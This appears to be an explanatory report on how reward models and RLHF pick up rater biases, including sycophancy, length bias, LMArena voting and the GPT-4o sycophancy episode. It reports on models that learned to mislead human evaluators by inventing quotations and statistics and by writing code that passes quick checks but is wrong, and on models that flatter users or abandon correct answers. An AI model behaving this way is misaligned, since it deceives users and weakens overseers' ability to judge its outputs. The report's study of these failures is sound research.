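One test of length used school mathematics problems, each with a generated wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would rank the short and padded correct solutions above the wrong one equally often. The OpenAssistant model did better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models did worse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

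Developers trained these newer models on data selected to reduce the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. But the models don't penalise length in general, since the Skywork-Reward-V2 models still did best on RM-Bench when the right answer was the more detailed or formatted one. They may reward detail but penalise padding, at least in mathematics.

To test hedging, the team compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A well-behaved reward model would prefer the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five models preferred the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The Skywork models' high scores on RM-Bench therefore don't mean that they resist every surface feature.

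Fein and colleagues then had the user suggest an answer. They used only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so adding one should not have changed the ranking.

| Reward model | Agreed with a right suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
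| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

Some changes in ranking are not due to sycophancy. The second model in the table switched away from the right answer about 11% of the time even when the user had suggested that answer, so changing the question was enough to alter some rankings. But the Allen Institute model almost always favored the user's suggestion when it was right, and still did so most of the time when it was wrong, which looks much more like a general tendency to agree.

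The team also tried to remove the biases without retraining. They estimated which direction in a reward model's internal activations corresponded to hedging, for example, and subtracted it before the model computed the score. This reduced the length and hedging biases and barely affected accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench. It did not work for agreement with the user, because models that agreed less with wrong suggestions also agreed less with right ones or got worse in other ways.

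### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

Specialist labels can teach a reward model to predict specialists' judgments. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had written based on the scientists' own recent papers. In total, 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. The team turned the ratings into preference labels by comparing hypotheses that the same scientist rated.

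Three leading public reward models predicted these preferences about as well as guessing. The team then trained its own reward models on the scientists' labels and tested them on ratings left out of training.

| Quality | Best public reward model | Trained on scientists' ratings: biology | Trained on scientists' ratings: social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 49% | 69% | 64% |
| Feasibility | 53% | 62% | 62% |
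| Probability of being true | 55% | 67% | 67% |

For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that peer reviewers at scientific conferences agree 61% of the time on which of two submissions is better. The reviewers were judging papers, often in other fields, so the reward models didn't beat scientists at the same task.

These results concern scientific judgment rather than factual error, because nobody yet knew which of the hypotheses were true. A public reward model that disagrees with a biologist about a promising experiment is therefore not necessarily rating a false claim highly. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a reward model that learned this preference would predict their ratings better without being more accurate about which hypotheses are true.

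The results also don't show that expertise explains why the new models did better than the public ones. The new models had trained on thousands of examples of this task, and the public models on none. A reward model trained on lay people's labels for the same hypotheses might also have done better than guessing, but the team didn't train one.

### Three possible sources of bias

A reward model's preference for polish could come from the raters, from the way the model learns, or from labels that AI models wrote. Raters are the simplest explanation when their choices lean the same way as the reward model's, as they do for lists and, to a lesser extent, for hedging and agreement with the user. Even then, the reward model's preference can be much stronger than the raters', as the test with capital cities suggests.

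Liu and colleagues trained all their standard reward models on the same 26 million pairs, yet in the Hard group of RM-Bench, the 8B model based on Llama scored 86.5% and the one based on Qwen scored 70.1%. The Llama model was nevertheless more likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Since the raters were the same, these differences probably reflect what the underlying language models had learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also identifies that earlier training as a source of bias.

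A reward model trained on preference labels can also pick the right answer for a poor reason. Chen and colleagues tested this with a reward model that compares two answers on several criteria and then picks a winner. Training it only on whether it picked the right winner raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of its verdicts on the criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. When the team also rewarded accurate verdicts on the criteria and gave guidance on choosing criteria, the figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8%. The reference verdicts may contain errors, because an AI model helped derive them from human comments.

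AI-written labels introduce preferences that human raters may not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their altered answers to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time. A reward model trained on the models' choices could become more sycophantic than one trained on crowd labels.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared three newer AI judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) with people on 27,734 pairs. The judges agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. All three tended to favour answers that emphasised concrete, measurable steps over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. Labels from AI judges might therefore penalise hedging too.

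On a separate set of Reddit questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers, while Reddit users preferred shorter and more casual ones. Across the academic and legal questions, the model agreed with users about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The study excluded questions with one correct answer from its main dataset, so its results show a difference in taste and don't establish whose preferred answers were more accurate.

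Human and AI preference labels are hard to separate in practice, because AI judges have usually learned from human preferences and many datasets mix the two. Tests can also favour one source. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the design of RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4-generated preferences.

### How to isolate the effect of crowd labels

The most direct evidence would come from the experiment proposed earlier, which trains one reward model on lay labels and another on expert labels for the same answers. Both would start from the same language model and use the same training settings. Researchers could then test them on new pairs of answers in which correctness and style vary separately, as in RM-Bench.

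If crowd labels cause the bias, a reward model trained on them should lose more accuracy than one trained on expert labels when the wrong answer has the better style. If both models lose the same amount, the cause is more likely to be the learning process or a preference that experts share. A third set of labels, from lay people with time and tools to check the answers, would separate the effect of expertise from that of careful checking. A fourth set, from AI judges, would measure the effect of AI-written labels.

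A brief search found no study comparing reward models trained on crowd labels with those trained on expert labels, although one may exist. Studies of other kinds of model have made this comparison, with conflicting results. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), which is about extracting information from medical texts, cites a 2018 study in which models trained on crowd and expert labels performed about equally well. The 2019 paper got a different result, and suggests this is because its task was harder and its experts were better qualified. They held advanced medical degrees, while the experts in the 2018 study were medical students.

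In the closest experiment with reward models, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of answer pairs with a similar mix of tasks. For one set, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain. For the last, they followed the full checking procedure, with search engines and AI assistants.

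| How annotators worked | Average score of the reward model | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without the new labels | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With notes on what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, the team trained a reward model on each set, and the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but differences between the sets are too small to explain the gain of 3.2. The annotators' own knowledge did not change, so the improvement must have come from the guidance and tools.

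The quantity of labels seems to matter less. In another test, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data and got no improvement over the starting model. But many of those labels came from AI models, so the result is weak evidence of what 12 million more crowd labels would do. The scores in the table are averages over several benchmarks, so they show that checking produced a better reward model overall, but not how much of the improvement came from a weaker preference for polish.

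## Experiments that train language models on imperfect human approval

A reward model's bias matters only if training on its scores changes a chatbot's answers. Testing this requires human judges, because a rising score doesn't show whether people find the new answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on imperfect measures of approval and had people judge answers from before and after training. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A 2026 reanalysis found serious faults in the training setup.

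### Reading and programming answers before and after RLHF

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each came with a question and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The language model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

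The team trained Llama 2 7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder 7B for programming, using three different rewards:

- **Task-specific (reading):** a reward model that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment.
- **General (reading):** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
- **Simple tests (programming):** a reward for passing the two easiest tests for the problem, with no model trained on human labels.

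The two tests stood in for a programmer's quick check. In a pilot study, programmers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The tests therefore imitate a hurried programmer reasonably well, but the programming results can't show what a reward model would learn from preference labels.

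For the reading task, the team hired 35 people through the freelancing website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. They lacked time more than expertise, since a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read in full.

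| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so approval rose without a matching improvement in the answers.

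The false positive rates are the best evidence that training made wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since the reading questions had two options, the model chose the same wrong option both times, and only its argument differed. The rates come from about 100 questions per task and reward, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

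Between 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators made more errors on the answers from after training, as did nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evaluators also didn't try less hard on these answers. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds against 540).

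After the model trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. This is partly because the team counted an unsure verdict as a rejection, so being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error.

The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. The reading model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was irrelevant or supported the other option. After training, its arguments were more consistent. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, the model initially argued for the wrong option in general terms. After training, it made up quotations with precise dollar figures, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the "statistics".

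In the programming task, wrong programs from before training often failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from after training could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, evaluators caught the program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the later one, which passed only 26.8%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests. This code was less polished, so optimisation can apparently exploit any weakness in how people check answers, not only a preference for good presentation.

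None of this requires an intention to mislead, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The problem therefore came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning.

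### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026). They repeated the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward, and got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models almost always gave the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question. Even before RLHF, the original team's model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

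The cause seemed to be that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the language model's response, not the passage. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

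They then gave both models the full passage. To make room for it, they switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original drop must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions, and they didn't test which. Their summary attributes the drop entirely to the missing text, which is more than this comparison supports. Restoring the missing text does explain most of the rise from near chance to 72%.

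The corrected experiment also differed slightly from ordinary RLHF, because the reward model's new instructions identified which quotations came from the passage. This made invented evidence easier to penalise. Developers can't count on such a check for most advice.

The reanalysis also has large gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. Accuracy alone can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing, and in the original study people approved more wrong answers even though correctness hardly changed.

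Better access to the facts could reduce the total harm even if each remaining error became harder to spot. If the corrected training had made wrong answers as convincing as the original did, the false positive rate would have risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would still have fallen, from about 24% to 20%. In the original experiment, where about half of the answers were wrong throughout, the same increase in the false positive rate would have raised that share from about 23% to 35%.

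The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

### The original team's response

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considered the flawed rewards part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. In a fuller reply, the original team said that a person with little time can't check a long article either, that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They stressed that they had never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They described the work as a "model organism", a system built to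 study a problem under controlled conditions.

The time limit is a reasonable argument for withholding the passage from the reward model, since the evaluators couldn't read all of it in three minutes. But they could search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The argument doesn't justify withholding the passage from the language model, which in ordinary use would have the document it was answering questions about.

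Describing the study as a model organism is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which says it studies a "standard RLHF pipeline". A reader in the public discussion made the same objection and noted that other papers had cited the study as a natural example of the problem. The critics say that the paper never mentions the missing passages. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, so few readers would have noticed that the reward model was not given it.

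The two teams still disagree, but more about how typical the training was than about the basic risk. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their reanalysis also does not overturn the result that people found the later wrong answers more convincing.

The study still shows that rewarding approval can favour persuasion when nothing checks that approval against the facts. This fits the earlier calculation, in which wrong answers became more common if no right answer was polished enough to compete. The shortened passages were an extreme case of this, because the model rarely had enough information to answer correctly without guessing. A chatbot may face a similar problem on questions beyond its knowledge, but on many others it can earn a higher reward by being right. The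 size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

### Which training stage makes models agree with users

Agreement with the user is easier to trace through training than persuasiveness, because a program can count how often a model abandons a correct answer. The preliminary link between RLHF and assertiveness came from comparing two unrelated models, but several 2026 studies follow the same model from one training stage to the next.

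Developers of the open models in these studies start with a base model, trained only to continue text. They fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on preference labels, usually with direct preference optimization. In the final stage, they often reward answers that a program can verify.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three model families and found that fine-tuning on examples generally added the most agreement, concluding that preference training was not the main source. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, instead found a large increase at the preference stage. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer in 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating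 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that the pattern varied.

| Study and model | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Blame The Preferences*, OLMo 3 | Rose by 8.0 points | Rose by 2.2 points | Rose by 11.7 points |
| Blank and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B | 12% at the end | 32% at the end | Stayed about the same |
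| Yao and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | Lowest of the three | Rose | Rose again |
| Yao and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | Highest of the three | Fell | Below the first stage |

The top two rows show conflicting results for the same model family, probably in part because the studies used different tests, which Yao and colleagues show can change the result. When a user's claim came before the question ("I think the answer is B"), even base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. But when the user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave way more often than its base model, and this was already true after fine-tuning on examples.

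The number of changed answers can also be a poor measure of a user's influence. A model changes its answer only if the effect of the user's claim exceeds the model's initial preference for that answer. Later training stages made the models much more confident in their answers, so they could change fewer of them even if users' claims affected them just as much.

None of these results isolates the effect of lay raters. Blank and colleagues found that most of the increase in how often OLMo 3 gave way to objections came from preference pairs that no human had judged. The chosen answer in each pair came from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one, on the assumption that the large model's answers would be better. The large model also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the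 team swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

A user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the full dataset, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in. The trained model apparently picked up the tendency to give in from many small differences between the two models' answers. An increase in agreement after preference training therefore doesn't prove that raters rewarded agreement. The same could happen with human labels if raters preferred one model's answers for good reasons and training also passed on that model's other habits.

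The effect depends on how developers choose the pairs of answers. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, in which an AI judge chose between answers from many models, made the model give way slightly less often. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the large and small models, it gave way more than twice as often.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a model agreed with users' false beliefs more often after RLHF than before. That fits their theory that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, but the comparison doesn't show whether the bias came from raters.

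### When harmful labels spread to other fields

Raters may be reliable in one field and not in another, so it matters whether their mistakes about medicine, for example, affect only how a reward model scores medical answers. Puri and Prakash (2026) tested this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* with two of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. They trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, always labelling the harmful answer as the better one. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and hedging.

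In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly identify the probable cause. The sound answer says a medical professional must see the child that day, while the harmful one says the parent usually doesn't need to go to the emergency department or call after hours unless the seizure returns or lasts more than five minutes.

Before this training, the Llama-based reward model preferred the sound answer in all 799 test pairs, which covered eight fields. After training on harmful medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields. For a version trained on harmful financial advice, the figure was 97%. The medical version's rate ranged from 55% on relationships to 100% on home safety.

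A routine quality check could easily miss the problem. The reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, still above the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9%. The reward model seems to have learned to favour plausible but bad advice, which is what the training pairs contained. It hadn't learned to favour every kind of harm, since its safety score was still 85.3% after the medical training and 89.8% after the financial training, down from 96.3%.

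Puri and Prakash also trained language models directly on the same pairs, using direct preference optimization, and the effect was weaker than in the reward models. The Llama model favoured the harmful answer in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%, and the Qwen model in about 30%, up from 22.5%. None of the 800 replies to open-ended questions met their threshold for misalignment. They didn't use the altered reward models to train a chatbot, so they haven't shown that a chatbot trained that way would start giving harmful advice.

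### Reversed labels and lay mistakes

Lay raters would be very unlikely to get all 1,000 labels wrong. By rough estimates from the medical studies, 54% to 76% of labels favoured the more accurate answer. Even at 54%, a reward model that fitted the labels exactly would score the accurate answer 0.16 higher. When every label favours the harmful answer, however, the Bradley-Terry formula sets no limit on the gap, because a larger lead for that answer always fits the labels better. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores further apart for as long as it runs.

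The reasons for the mistakes also differ. Puri and Prakash kept length and hedging similar, so the main consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers was the quality of the advice. A lay rater may prefer the harmful answer about the seizure because it is reassuring, and would then also prefer correct reassuring answers. A reward model can fit such labels by favouring reassurance, and could then do the same in other fields.

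A control experiment in the same study comes closer to this situation. Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was always chosen. After training, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, including 22% of the medical ones, compared with none before. The politer training answers also tended to be less specific, and the harmful test answers more reassuring, which may explain the change. Labels that favour manner over content can therefore do some damage even when every chosen answer is sound, though far less than reversed labels do.

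Lay mistakes should also be most common where the better answer is hard to identify. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much the location of errors matters by training small reward models on a public set of human preferences with 30% of the labels reversed. One model changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest difference in reward, compared with 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest difference. Reversing every label on the hard pairs overstates lay error, since lay raters would get many of those pairs right.

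Wu's results also suggest that random label errors can do harm beyond the loss of information, by making a reward model rely more on length when it ranks answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of randomly reversed labels rose from zero to 50%, the point at which the labels carried no information about preferences.

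## Evidence from user votes on deployed chatbots

The experiments in the previous section used small models that few people talked to. Users of deployed chatbots also rate answers, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or by choosing between two answers on comparison sites such as LMArena. Developers can use either kind of vote to train a model or to decide whether to release it.

### How users differ from paid raters

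Chatbot users ask their own questions and decide for themselves what makes an answer good, whereas paid raters usually follow written criteria to judge answers to questions someone else chose. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper of the site now called LMArena, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked users to compare answers instead of scoring them because a consistent scoring guide is hard to apply across so many people. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, so most had little practice.

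Users do have one advantage as judges, because only the person who wrote a question knows what they meant by it, as Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search Arena*. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, and someone who asks about a belief they already hold may like an answer that agrees with it.

Some users also vote very quickly. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day vote held online and at an AI conference, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This and other checks removed 23% of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685.

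Researchers usually cannot tell which voters are lay raters. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, but this is little evidence of what they know about medicine or law. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it used do not identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times.

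### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the new version was too flattering and agreeable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained the episode in two statements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI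 believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
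- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between measured user approval and a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval and expert judgment clearly conflicted here, but unlike in the medical studies, the experts specialised in how models should behave, not in the subjects users asked about. These testers noticed a change in the model's manner. Users also helped to expose the problem, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend. People may enjoy flattery when they rate an answer but tire of it after two days, or the users who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs up. OpenAI said it would give more weight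 to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI mostly listed harms other than factual errors, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. If a user plans to resign tomorrow without savings and the chatbot calls the plan courageous, a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. OpenAI did not report in either statement whether the update made the model less accurate. The case is therefore better evidence that users' ratings reward agreement, as some reward models do, than that they reward confident mistakes.

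Even that conclusion is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a test of the new reward signal in isolation, the signal's weight, or the number of users in the trial. Its first statement also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of its training process, so the update may have differed mainly in how directly or heavily it used them.

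### How votes become rankings

On LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads two answers and chooses one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to score each model, rather than each answer. Such rankings commonly use a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, so a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

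These votes can affect training as well as models' reputations. LMArena tells its users that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained", and one of the reward models in the disputed reading experiment was trained on the site's votes.

Users' comparisons between two answers seem steadier over time than their judgements of whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same voter, so new voters don't explain the whole increase. But during 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

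Voters had become harder to please, but apparently no better at telling a stronger model from a weaker one. If experience had taught them to catch errors they used to miss, the stronger model would probably have gained votes. The data contain no questions or answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not check this directly. Their result also suggests a problem with thumbs ratings, which users give to one answer at a time, because a thumbs up from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024.

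### Second opinions on public votes

Four groups have re-examined samples of votes from public comparison sites. All of them had some interest in the result.

| Source | Who judged again | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Graduate students at the founders' university | 160 comparisons | Disagreed with voters 17% to 27% of the time |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Three expert annotators | 100 votes | Disagreed 32% of the time, leaving out ties |
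| *SciArena* | Three of the site's creators | 133 votes | Called 9% wrong and 17% debatable |
| Surge AI | Not stated | 500 votes | Disagreed with 52% |

Chiang and colleagues gave the students the questions and answers without the votes and asked them to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students also disagreed with each other 10% to 21% of the time, often because the question had no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students weren't specialists in every topic, so the gap probably comes more from their careful checking than from their expertise.

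The voters' mistakes narrowed the gap between models without reversing it. GPT-4 Turbo beat the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of the voters' comparisons and in 87% to 89% of the students'. Errors of that size could easily change the ranking of two closely matched models.

Miroyan and colleagues wanted only to show that people weren't voting at random. Their annotators agreed with 68% of the votes, compared with the 50% expected from random voting, but could not know exactly what each user had wanted.

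*SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature. The reviewers took 50 votes each and left out 17 on topics they didn't know. They judged whether each vote was reasonable, which is a more lenient test than choosing an answer independently and checking whether it matches the vote.

Surge AI reports by far the worst result, and it sells human-labelled data, so it benefits if developers distrust free public votes. It doesn't explain who judged the answers, how it selected the votes or how it counted ties. Voters have four options, so the 52% disagreement may include cases where the voter picked a winner and Surge would have called a tie. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that voters did slightly worse than a coin toss by Surge's standard, as it would if every judgment were a choice between two answers.

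At least one of Surge's examples is easy to verify. A voter preferred an answer in which a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. The example shows that a wrong answer can win a vote, but not how often this happens.

None of the four sources gives the share of votes in which a factually wrong answer beat a right one. Specialists could estimate it from an Arena dataset that contains the full conversations behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes this dataset as the latest public release.

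Citations provide a more direct test of whether voters reward answers for looking reliable. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model check whether the web pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims attached to them. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), but favoured answers with more irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.27). The researchers who voted on SciArena favoured answers with supporting citations (0.155) and disfavoured those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154).

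Expertise may explain part of this contrast, but the sites also differed in other ways. The SciArena team trained its first 102 voters for an hour, removed most formatting from the answers and gave both models the same papers. Both analyses are correlational, so an answer with irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason.

### Adjusting rankings for length and formatting

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published a way to separate a model's style from its substance in *Does style matter?*. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the predicted vote depends on the two models' scores and on how much their answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. It measures the length difference relative to the answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference barely counts between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but counts a lot between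 answers of 40 and 20.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three formatting features exceeded 0.031. If length was measured in standard deviations, as is usual in such models, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. That small advantage was enough to change several models' rankings. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same.

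LMArena extended the method in 2025 to cover emoji and emotional tone, as classified by an AI model. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

The adjustment can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may be more useful because it explains its reasoning, and the adjustment then takes away credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls the analysis observational. The adjustment also leaves in mistakes that voters make because they don't know which answer is right. If both answers to the Python question had the same length, formatting and tone, and the voter picked the wrong one, the measured style difference would be zero and the mistaken vote would count in full.

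The adjustment also applies only to the ranking, so developers who train a reward model on the original votes still train it on the voters' preference for long answers unless they correct for that separately.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Malik (2025) reported in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* that the model ranked second on LMArena, but that the ranked version was an experimental one Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

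Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

The Decoder (2025) reported that, in the released comparisons, the experimental version tended to write longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It ranked lower when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji, so its style probably explains part of its success.

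Meta's customisation may have improved the answers in ways other than style, and the rankings can't separate those improvements from the effect of style. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public version 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of benchmark results, but gives no result for the experimental version. The case shows that a model tuned for human preference can rank near the top. Without a comparison of the two versions' factual accuracy, it doesn't show that voters preferred a less accurate model.
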